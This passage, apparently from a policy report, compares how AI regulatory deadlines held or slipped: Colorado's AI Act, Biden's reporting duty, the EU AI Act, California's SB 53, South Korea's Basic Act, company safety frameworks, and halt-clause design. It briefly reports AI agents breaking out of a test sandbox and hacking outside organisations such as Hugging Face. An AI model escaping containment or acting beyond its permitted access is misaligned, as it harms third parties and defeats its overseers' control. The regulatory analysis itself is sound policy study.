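Federal pressure may have hurried the legislators, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to change the law. Polis had asked for changes in 2024, and the first postponement came more than three months before Trump's order. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the replacement as the result of several years' negotiation between people who wanted more protection for consumers and people worried about the cost. Many in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 Act, is the first sponsor named on both the postponement and the replacement, which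 suggests that the replacement was more a compromise than a simple defeat.

### The deadlines in Biden's executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave about 50 federal bodies nearly 150 tasks, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Agencies had to publish guidelines, write reports, set up task forces and hire AI specialists, often within 90, 180 or 270 days.

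The White House kept a count of what agencies had finished, and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) and two other Stanford groups kept an independent count.

| Deadline | White House count | Stanford HAI count |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (28 January 2024) | All due tasks complete | 11 of 21 confirmed |
| 180 days (27 April 2024) | All due tasks complete | 49 of 69 confirmed |
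| 270 days (26 July 2024) | All due tasks complete | None |
| One year (30 October 2024) | All due tasks complete, more than 100 in total | None |

The two counts measured different things. The White House (2024) relied on what agencies reported. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) marked a task as implemented only if there was enough public evidence beyond the White House's fact sheet. A pilot programme to give researchers computing power easily met this standard because it had a website and several agencies had announced it. A new AI working group at the Department of Transportation did not, because Stanford HAI found no specific evidence of it outside the fact sheet.

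Beyond the 11 of 21 tasks that Stanford counted as complete, the researchers found eight in progress and could not verify the other two, so agencies did not necessarily miss ten deadlines. "In progress" covered tasks that were partly done, tasks that needed continuing work, and cases where the evidence was unclear. Some secrecy was also reasonable, because publishing an assessment of how AI could endanger power grids or water systems, for example, might help an attacker.

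The White House judged its own work generously, though. At 270 days, it listed a report on AI models with downloadable weights as complete when the Commerce Department had "prepared and will soon release" it. MeriTalk reports that officials also met a deadline by delivering a national security memorandum to the president. The order may have required only delivery, but outsiders could not check when that happened. Stanford last updated its tracker in June 2024, so it can't be used to check the later claims.

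Agencies probably met or nearly met most of the deadlines, a much better record than Sylvester cites for deadlines set by Congress. One likely reason is that the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies, and this White House published a progress report every few months. The tasks were also easier than many that Congress sets, since an agency can usually finish a report on time by making it shorter.

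### The duty to report on powerful models

The order's most important safety deadline gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies to report on their most powerful AI models. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. It initially covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

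Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. The White House said the requirement had been implemented. Stanford HAI's tracker listed it as "in progress", partly because Commerce had not said which companies had to comply and partly because the requirement involved continuing work.

A survey was a quick way to meet the deadline, but it collected information only once. Commerce proposed a permanent rule on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

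By then the election was eight weeks away, and Trump had promised to repeal the order. Some people still expected the agencies' work under it to last. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios (2024) that it would make no sense for the next president to throw that work away and start again.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 131 days after Commerce proposed the rule and before it had issued a final version. A new order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. Carson was partly right, since a report cannot be unpublished, but work that depended on continuing authority was vulnerable. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* notes that the government also rescinded its 2024 policy on how agencies should manage their own use of AI, which the Biden White House had counted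 among its achievements.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that Commerce's spring 2025 agenda still listed the reporting rule at the "final rule stage". The listing probably means little, because agencies often leave rules on these agendas long after they stop working on them. In practice, the reporting duty ended when the order did, six days short of a year after the survey went out.

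If Commerce had finished the rule, Trump could not have revoked it just by signing an order. Agencies normally have to propose the repeal of a final regulation, take comments and give reasons that can hold up in court. The 2023 order's 90-day deadline encouraged Commerce to start quickly, but the order set no date for making the duty permanent.

Trump restored federal oversight in a voluntary form on 2 June 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) describes a plan for developers to give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, compares this with the duty Trump had revoked, but that duty was compulsory and applied from the planning stage.

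The new order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ended public access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, by putting export controls on them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this made the programme voluntary in name only. The government evidently did not need a schedule or a new law to keep a model from the public.

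### Who could undo the deadlines

Counting only the dates, the federal order did far better than Colorado. Agencies met most of its deadlines, while Colorado abandoned both of the dates it set for the 2024 Act. Yet companies in Colorado are due to have new duties on 1 January 2027, and the federal reporting duty is gone. (California's SB 53 now requires large developers to report some safety information to the state.)

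The two measures differed mainly in what it took to change them. Opponents of Colorado's Act needed a majority in both chambers and the governor's signature before the application date, or its duties would begin. They failed in the spring of 2025 and got only a delay in August. The final deal kept some consumer rights, perhaps because doing nothing would have left the stricter law in place. Trump could revoke the executive order without anyone's agreement and without offering a replacement.

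Lead time also mattered. Colorado's legislators left more than 20 months between signing and application, which gave companies time to prepare and opponents time to organise. Biden's 90-day deadline for developers left little time to block the duty before it began. That made the deadline easier to meet, but the next president could still revoke the duty.

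## Deadlines that held, and what set them apart

Most of the cases so far, including Colorado's Act and the federal reporting duty, are deadlines that slipped, so they can make deadlines look more fragile than they are. Duties under the EU AI Act (its bans and its rules for general-purpose models), California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act began on the dates first set. Of the three, only California's law let the authorities seek a fine from the first day.

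### The EU's bans and general-purpose duties

The AI Act's first bans applied from 2 February 2025. Andrews's *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect* lists social scoring, databases of scraped face images, and emotion detection in schools and workplaces among the banned practices.

Most of the penalty provisions did not take effect until that August. DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that even then they only required member states to write their own rules on fines, and that many powers to investigate would not begin for another year. For eighteen months, a company that broke the bans faced little risk of punishment by an AI regulator. When the Commission wanted to investigate xAI's Grok in January 2026, it used a different digital law, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

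Enforcement of the bans began on 2 August 2026, with the work split between the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) concedes that much depends on member states naming and funding those authorities, which most had not finished doing. There is no sign yet of a fine for a banned practice.

The duties for general-purpose models also began on time, on 2 August 2025, although the code of practice was late. Providers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not compel compliance for the first year, so the AI Office held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission also planned to rely on alerts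 from a panel of independent scientists during that year. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, ten months into the year (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on schedule in August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, fine providers up to 3 percent of their global turnover, and make them withdraw models from the market. The procedural rules for evaluations and fines were eight days late, entering into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

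The AI Office used its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers and had found the earlier supervision very cooperative. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported dozens of recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* listed cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the topics covered.

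In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models. If they are right, the Commission met its deadline for enforcing the rules but can't apply them to the incidents that worried people most.

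Staffing is another limit. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its main duties began 94 days later, on 1 January 2026. Developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

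The date, the duties and the penalty all held. Opponents had little chance to postpone them because the legislature had adjourned in mid-September and did not return until 5 January. The duties also required little extra work from most of the affected companies, which already had frameworks.

Most of the bargaining over California's SB 53 took place before the law had a deadline to postpone. Newsom vetoed an earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed SB 53 only after its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had softened it to overcome the industry's objections, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes. In Colorado, legislators weakened the law's duties after the governor had signed it. California's deadline held partly because SB 53 required less to begin with, so comparing only the dates would overstate the state's firmness.

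The law's limits showed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. But the definition covers few incidents less serious than death, injury or catastrophic risk, and according to KQED, it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The state agreed that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

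The attorney general is investigating the hack anyway and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions the industry's compliance with "California laws" in general, so the investigation may not be meant to enforce SB 53. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) takes the more sympathetic view that SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later laws, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. Legislators could leave these questions open because a company can publish its own policy without waiting for the answers.

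### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, as planned. Among other things, it requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk systems. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the fines are modest, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000). *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, by the Korean journalist 심 (2026), describes a first year aimed at guidance more than punishment.

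Companies have needed the guidance. By late September the government's support desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the transparency duties, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Detailed guidelines existed by then, but companies were still unsure what they had to label and which systems counted as high-impact. In November, a lawyer quoted in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) criticised the Act for leaving it unclear who bears which duty.

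Legislators have amended the Act since it took effect, but the changes that began on 21 July mainly concern support for people who have trouble using AI and purchases of AI products by public bodies, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

South Korea had much the same problem as the EU: companies couldn't tell whether their systems were covered. The EU postponed the duty, while South Korea brought it into force and delayed the fines. The weakness of the Korean approach is that officials could extend the grace period without a vote in the National Assembly. If they keep extending it, companies will have little reason to obey the duty, even though it is in force.

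### Comparing the cases

The costs in the table are rough judgements relative to the size of the companies or public bodies concerned.

| Case | Kind of limit | Who could change it | Default | Cost of complying | Preparatory work needed | Outcome | Stated reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: bans | Calendar date | EU legislators | Duty begins | Low for most | For enforcement only | Held; enforced 18 months later | None needed |
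| AI Act: general-purpose models | Calendar date | EU legislators | Duty begins | Moderate | Code of practice, finished late | Held; enforceable a year later, as planned | None needed |
| SB 53 | Calendar date | State legislature and governor | Duty begins | Low | Little | Held, with penalties | None needed |
| Korean AI Basic Act | Calendar date | National Assembly; officials for fines | Duty begins | Low to moderate | Guidelines | Held, without fines | Time to adjust |
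| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Event | Its board | No release without them | High | New security and classifiers | Held, after narrowing on insiders | Insiders add little risk |
| Anthropic: testing interval | Repeating schedule | Its board | Nothing automatic | Low | Better test methods | Missed by three days, then moved | Better tests |
| Anthropic: defining ASL-4 | Event | Its board | Training stops | Moderate | Research on tests | Removed | Needless complexity |
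| Anthropic: pause clause | Event | Its board | Training or release stops | Very high | Unbuilt safeguards | Made conditional | Rivals would continue |
| OpenAI: Critical safeguards | Event | Its leadership | Development halts | High | A new standard | Framework update late; work partly paused | None clear |
| OpenAI: computing for alignment | Four-year period | Its leadership | Nothing automatic | High | None | Apparently missed | None given |
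| Seoul: publishing a framework | Calendar date | Each company | Nothing automatic | Low | None | Missed by 8 of 20 | Mostly none |
| xAI: final policy | Calendar date | xAI | Nothing automatic | Low | None | Missed by 102 days | None given |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro report | Event | Google | Nothing automatic | Low | None | Late | Release was "experimental" |
| AI Act: standards and guidelines | Calendar dates | Commission or legislators | Nothing automatic | Moderate | Was itself preparation | Missed | Complexity; more consultation |
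| AI Act: high-risk duties | Calendar dates | EU legislators | Duty begins | High | Standards, guidelines, authorities | Moved and narrowed | Preparation was late |
| Colorado's AI Act | Calendar date | State legislature and governor | Duty begins | Moderate to high | Little | Moved, then replaced | Burden on business |
| US reporting duty | 90 days, then ongoing | The president | Lasts until revoked | Low | A permanent rule | Begun, then removed | Barrier to innovation |

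### Why a sensible deadline can stop being sensible

Some promises are no longer worth keeping when they fall due. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government's best plan at the outset may not be its best choice later, even if its aims haven't changed and it has learned nothing new. This problem, called time inconsistency, arises because people act on what they expect the government to do.

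"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and could discourage building by refusing ever to pay for flood defences. But people expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them.

An AI deadline can work the same way. Suppose a new duty is worth 10 to the public, and companies that prepare for it spend a total of 4. If the duty begins when they are unprepared, rushed work and withdrawn products cost them 15. The table shows the combined total for the public and the companies.

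| | Duty begins on time | Government postpones |
|---|---|---|
| Companies prepared | 10 − 4 = 6 | −4 |
| Companies did not prepare | 10 − 15 = −5 | 0 |

The government should bring the duty into force if companies have prepared, but it does better to postpone if they haven't. Companies can predict this, so they don't spend money preparing and wait for the delay. The result is 0 instead of the 6 that was available, even though the government valued the duty the same throughout.

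The deadline becomes believable if political effort or embarrassment lowers the government's payoff from postponing below −5. If that payoff is −6, the government would rather start the duty against unprepared companies (−5) than delay. Companies that understand this will spend 4 on preparing to avoid losing 15.

A government is unlikely to postpone a law because one company isn't ready, so a company hoping for a delay needs some reason to think others are also waiting to comply. Colorado's governor gave companies such a reason when he asked for changes to the Act on the day he signed it.

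On the same figures, a delay would be justified if missing standards raised the cost of preparing from 4 to 12, because the duty would then be worth −2 even with every company doing its best. The EU's legislators said they were in roughly this position in 2026. Outsiders have trouble checking such a claim, since companies that could have prepared also complain about the cost.

Anthropic's pause clause fits the time-inconsistency argument fairly well. The promise earned the company trust in 2023 and would restrict it little until a model reached a threshold. By 2026 the company had already benefited from the promise, and most of the restrictions were still to come. But Anthropic says it had learned something new about both the tests and the politics, and if so, time inconsistency does not fully explain the change.

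### Evidence from US agencies

Gersen and O'Connell tested how much statutory deadlines change what US agencies do. They compared rules with and without deadlines over roughly two decades, using the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly federal list of the rules agencies are working on. Deadlines sped agencies up modestly. Agencies working to a deadline also seemed more willing to skip the usual public comment.

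The comparison has a weakness, because Congress doesn't set deadlines at random. It may set them for rules it expects an agency to neglect, which would make deadlines look less effective than they are, or for rules that already have strong support, which would make them look more effective.

Agencies also miss many of these deadlines. Sylvester put the share at more than half, and the record in environmental law was once worse. Lazarus (1991), in *The Tragedy of Distrust in the Implementation of Federal Environmental Law*, reported that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had met only about 14 percent of the deadlines Congress gave it. The usual remedy is a lawsuit to make the agency act, which often produces a new deadline.

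Congress set a harsher consequence for delay in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. If the EPA had not set treatment standards for a group of hazardous wastes by 8 May 1990, companies could no longer dispose of those wastes on land. This kind of default, known as a hammer, gave industry as much reason as anyone to want the standards finished. The EPA met the deadline, issuing the last large set of standards that day, but it allowed up to two more years for some wastes because there were too few plants to treat them.

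The AI Act's high-risk duties included something similar on paper, but it put pressure on companies, which lobbied for a new date, rather than on the bodies that were late.

Meeting a deadline can reduce the quality of the work. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, studied the time limits that the US drug regulator has worked under since 1992. They found that drugs approved in the last two months before a limit were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The regulator's staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, an approval made on time may be less reliable than a late one, and the same could be true of a standard or a safety test.

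### Competition, readiness and ease of amendment

Competition is the reason companies most often give for weakening a promise. If it is the main cause, duties that also bind a company's rivals should hold better than duties it takes on alone. Anthropic's pause clause, which bound only Anthropic, was weakened, while SB 53 and the EU's general-purpose rules, which apply to its rivals too, held. OpenAI's neglect of its computing pledge may also fit this pattern, since its products needed the same chips.

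Competition between companies is a poor explanation for the delays to the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's Act, because both would have bound every company selling there. Lawmakers in Europe and Colorado may also have feared losing business to places with lighter rules, but lawmakers in California and South Korea had the same fear and kept their dates. Nor does competition explain xAI's unfinished policy or the eight missing Seoul frameworks well, because writing a document hardly slows a company down.

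Lack of readiness accounts for the EU's late standards and the postponement that followed, and it partly accounts for OpenAI having no written standard for Critical models when it needed one. It does not explain why the general-purpose duties went ahead even though the code was late, or why South Korea went ahead even though companies could not tell what was covered. It also does not explain Colorado's delay, since companies there had no comparable set of technical standards to wait for, or the revocation of Biden's order. Readiness also depends on whether companies expect the deadline to hold, because those that expect a delay prepare less and can then truthfully say they are not ready.

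How easily a deadline could be changed explains more of the outcomes in the table. Trump could end the reporting duty with a signature. Company boards could rewrite their own frameworks, and mostly did. Only legislation could change the four legal duties that held. Officials could suspend South Korea's fines by themselves, and those fines did not start when the duties did.

Even so, ease of amendment can't explain why the AI Act's high-risk duties were postponed and its general-purpose duties weren't. Both were in the same law, and changing either took the same institutions and procedure. The executives who wrote to the Commission in July 2025 wanted both postponed but got only the high-risk delay. Ease of amendment also doesn't explain why Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which its board could have weakened much further than it did.

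The two groups of AI Act duties differed in several ways. The general-purpose rules affected fewer, larger companies, and their code of practice had a fallback. They also carried no fines for the first year, so companies had less to gain from fighting the date. Any of these differences might explain why the general-purpose deadline held, and a single comparison can't separate their effects.

Cost predicts whether a deadline held about as well as ease of amendment does. ASL-3 is the only high-cost duty in the table that held in full. Several low-cost duties also slipped, but apart from the US reporting duty, these were mostly voluntary promises with nothing to enforce them. A plausible reading is that a deadline is fairly likely to hold if the duty is both low-cost and legally binding, and much less likely otherwise.

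That reading comes from looking at the outcomes first. With seventeen cases and seven features, someone could find a pattern to fit almost any result. The cases also aren't independent, since four come from the AI Act and four from Anthropic. And a type of deadline that failed half the time would still hold four times in a row one time in sixteen.

There has also been little time for deadlines in the two newest laws to slip. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the Korean Act for ten. The AI Act had also been in force for eleven months when the Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025.

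## What the cases imply for a halt with a deadline

Stopping a frontier training run would cost a developer far more than publishing a framework or labelling AI-generated images, so a halt belongs with the costly duties, most of which were postponed. Drafters cannot avoid that cost, but they can decide what happens if the deadline arrives and nobody has acted, and the cases give some idea of how much that choice matters.

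### One clause with two defaults

Suppose a law requires AI developers to report any model that reaches a capability threshold, and a developer reports one on 1 March while still training it. The regulator has 90 days, until 30 May, to test the model and examine the safeguards. Under version A of the law, the regulator can order a halt within the 90 days, and training continues if it doesn't. Under version B, training stops on day 90 unless the regulator has allowed it to continue.

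The two versions give different results only when the regulator fails to decide in time, so the advantage of B depends on how often that happens. The chances in this table are invented.

| What the regulator does by day 90 | Chance | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the model too dangerous | 30% | Training stops | Training stops |
| Finds the safeguards adequate | 30% | Training continues | Training continues |
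| Reaches no decision | 40% | Training continues | Training stops |
| Total chance of a halt | | 30% | 70% |

A 40 percent chance of no decision is not extreme, given how often US agencies and EU member states have missed their legal deadlines.

The totals assume that nobody changes the law. If legislators cancelled half of all halts, the chances would fall to 15 percent under A and 35 percent under B. But they would probably cancel a larger share of the halts under B, because a halt that nobody decided on is harder to defend than one based on a finding of danger. If they cancelled half of the halts under A and four-fifths of those under B, the chances would be about equal, at 15 percent under A and 14 percent under B.

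### Late standards and a redefined threshold

The first European standard for high-risk AI took legal effect about 18 months after the original deadline. If the regulator in the example has no agreed test by 1 March, version A fails. A developer could easily challenge a halt order that had no recognised test behind it, so a cautious regulator would wait, and training would continue on 30 May. The developer would also have no reason to help finish the standard.

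Under version B, the training run stops if the standard is missing, so the developer has as much reason as anyone to want it finished. Companies were in a similar position under the US hazardous waste law of 1984.

But the EU's high-risk duties also applied by default, and the missing standards became the main official argument for postponing them. A developer under B could truthfully tell legislators that its training run had stopped because a committee was late. The regulator might also approve the run on weak evidence to avoid blame for the delay, as the US drug regulator may have rushed approvals before its time limits. Some of the 40 percent would therefore become hurried approvals.

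A developer could avoid both versions equally well by redefining the threshold. The 90 days begin with a report, and a developer that can argue its model is still below the threshold does not have to file one. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research twice in five months, and OpenAI raised its Critical thresholds for biology and AI research in 2025. If the law let developers write their own thresholds, as California's does, a developer could avoid A or B with one edit. Developers would have more reason to do this under B, where a report is more likely to lead to a halt.

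### Rivals and extensions

Suppose a rival in the same country has an equally capable model but doesn't report it until 1 June. Under version B, the first developer stops on 30 May, while the rival can train until 30 August. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that even six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Three months could therefore change who leads, and the law would have penalised the more honest company. One report could instead start the countdown for every model of similar ability, but then the regulator would have to know how capable other developers' models are.

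A law in one country can't stop a rival abroad under either default. Under A, the regulator can let the domestic developer proceed by staying silent, while under B it has to sign an approval, and the public can ask whether the model is safe or the regulator is just worried about the rival. This added openness would be of little value if the law accepted a rival's progress as a reason to approve, because B would then depend on competitors in much the way Anthropic's duty to delay now does.

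Under version A, opponents of a halt gain from inaction, so they don't need to extend the deadline. Under version B, they have to win a vote by 30 May. The short deadline makes that harder, since the Digital Omnibus took far longer than 90 days to pass. But Colorado's legislators passed their replacement law 11 days after its introduction, and the August 2025 postponement passed both chambers and got the governor's signature within four days. Opponents can also start lobbying before the countdown begins, because a developer will often know months ahead that it is approaching a threshold.

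B fails just as A does if a majority wants training to continue, because whoever can amend the clause can move the date. The legislators who set the date may themselves come to prefer a delay (the time-inconsistency problem). B is most useful when the legislature is deadlocked, as Colorado's was in the spring of 2025, but even there the legislators agreed on a new date before the duty began.

### Ways to make a halt harder to undo

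Version B already removes the need for a halt order, but someone still has to notice and act if the developer keeps training. The law could go further by making the developer's training permit expire on day 90 and forbidding data centres to run the job without a valid permit. The developer would then need another company's cooperation to break the law.

This kind of automatic effect makes accidents more likely. A harmless model could lose its permit because the regulator was as thinly staffed as the EU's AI Office or received several reports in the same month.

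Another remedy is to cap extensions, for example by allowing a single 60-day extension. Without a cap, whoever sets the date could keep renewing a temporary delay, as happened with the REAL ID Act. But some evidence, such as results of a laboratory trial like Anthropic's, may take longer than 150 days to collect, and a regulator with no extensions left would have to decide without it.

The law could also require more votes to extend the deadline than to enforce it. The final vote on the Digital Omnibus in the European Parliament shows how much would depend on the counting rule. If postponement had needed two-thirds of all recorded votes, including abstentions, the 423 votes in favour would have fallen 13 short. If abstentions did not count, it would have passed easily with 88 percent. (Some of those who abstained might have voted differently if abstaining could have blocked the law.)

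Requiring more votes to extend a deadline than to enforce it lets a minority keep a mistaken halt in place. The rule is also hard to make permanent, because in many countries an ordinary majority can repeal a statute along with any voting rule it contains. It would work better for extensions granted by the regulator. A five-member board might need three votes to enforce the deadline and four to extend it, though the legislature could still overrule the board.

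The obvious remedy for late standards is for the law to name an interim test in advance. For instance, an outside evaluator could run the tests in the developer's own safety framework, and the regulator would base its decisions on the results until the standard was ready. The EU's code of practice had a similar fallback.

Choosing the interim test would be difficult, as Anthropic's inconclusive quick tests of biological knowledge showed. Depending on how strict it was, a test of this kind would stop almost every new frontier model or almost none. Anyone who preferred the interim test to the expected standard would also have a reason to delay the standard.

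None of these remedies helps if the developer never reports crossing the threshold. An outside judge with enough access could declare the threshold crossed and start the clock itself. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a responsible third party should sign off on high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve AI capabilities rapidly, partly to assure each developer that the others are also behaving responsibly.

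Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. It agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR reported that AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). A halt provision aimed at automated research would need this sort of evidence, but METR cannot order Anthropic to stop.

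An outside judge needs scarce specialists and access to trade secrets, and may come to depend on the companies it examines for both. Politicians can also replace a judge whose decisions they dislike. Even so, an outside judge seems the most valuable remedy, because the others matter only after somebody has started the countdown to the deadline.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The United Nations tested a default like version B in September 2025. Ten years earlier, the Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran to support a deal limiting the country's nuclear programme. If any party to the deal notified the Council of a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief. Otherwise, the old sanctions would return automatically (UN News, 2025).

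France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief got 4 votes in favour and 9 against, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia and China then proposed a draft that would have postponed the sanctions by six months, to 18 April 2026, and allowed further extensions, as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) describes. The draft failed on 26 September by the same margin, according to Iran International's *UN rejects Russian-Chinese push to delay Iran sanctions snapback* (2025), and the sanctions returned the next day.

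The default, under which the sanctions returned unless the Security Council acted, almost certainly changed the outcome. A Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. If restoring the sanctions had required a new resolution, the nine members who opposed the relief would have been just enough to pass it, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

The mechanism also avoided some of the problems that delayed the EU's rules. The Security Council had written the sanctions years before, so nobody had to draft new standards. Other governments could start the countdown without waiting for Iran to report itself. Extending the sanctions relief was harder than letting it end, since a single permanent member could block an extension.

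The Council case has serious limits as a precedent for an AI halt. Council members were restraining a country that had no vote there, while legislators considering a halt would be restraining companies that employ their voters and fund their campaigns. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump.

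The timing was also unusual. The United Nations notes that the arrangement was due to expire in October 2025, so the European governments had to use the mechanism before then or lose it. An AI regulator whose power to act never expired would not face that choice.

An automatic rule also depends on people accepting that someone has properly triggered it. The United States tried to bring back the same sanctions in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. The attempt failed because most of the Council held that the United States no longer had the right to give notice. Developers could similarly dispute the start of a halt by arguing that their model had not crossed the threshold.

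A default also does not guarantee enforcement. At the September 2025 meeting, one Council member insisted that all states were obliged to comply, according to the United Nations record, but Russia and China had just voted to delay the sanctions. *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote* (Mishra, 2025) quotes Iran describing their return as "lacking any legal or logical justification". The precedent shows that a default can change legal obligations without a new vote, even when powerful states object, but it is weaker evidence about what those states will then do.

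### Objections to a rigid date

Under version B, an undecided case has the same result as a dangerous one. In the earlier example, 40 of every 100 reports end in a halt without any finding. If a quarter of those 40 models are dangerous, B stops 10 dangerous models that A would have let through, along with 30 harmless ones. On these figures, B is worthwhile if stopping one dangerous model does more good than stopping three harmless ones does harm.

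People who expect catastrophic harm from a dangerous model will accept that trade easily. They can also point out that a mistaken halt is easier to reverse than a missed one, because a regulator can still approve a run on day 100, but nobody can recall a model that has escaped or been stolen. But each needless halt gives legislators another reason to repeal the law, so a clause that stops too many harmless models may be gone by the time a dangerous one appears.

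The objection about rivals is stronger for foreign rivals. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that he would combine domestic regulation with tighter controls on chip exports and Chinese access to data centres, and stronger protection against the theft of model weights. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

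These measures might allow a delay of some months. They don't resolve the objection to a halt that could last for years, because a country that is behind eventually catches up with one that has stopped. Only an agreement that binds both countries would do that.

Some critics think a company should stop even without such an agreement. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. This moral argument would persuade someone who shares Häggström's estimate of the danger, but it gives little reason to expect that a company which doesn't share the estimate will stop.

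Rigid dates also discourage honest reports, as GovAI argued about Anthropic's old pause clause. Constantin mentions that in November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Its policy at the time did not require a halt solely because the threshold was crossed. The admission fits GovAI's argument, although METR's presence may also have made it hard to hide that the threshold had been met.

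OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 is evidence against this, because it promptly disclosed its suspicion about Astra even though its framework included a duty to halt. But OpenAI could limit the halt by specifying safeguards itself, which it could not do under B. A developer that expected a full stop 90 days after its report would have more reason to test late or interpret ambiguous results generously.

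### From the pause letter to treaty drafts

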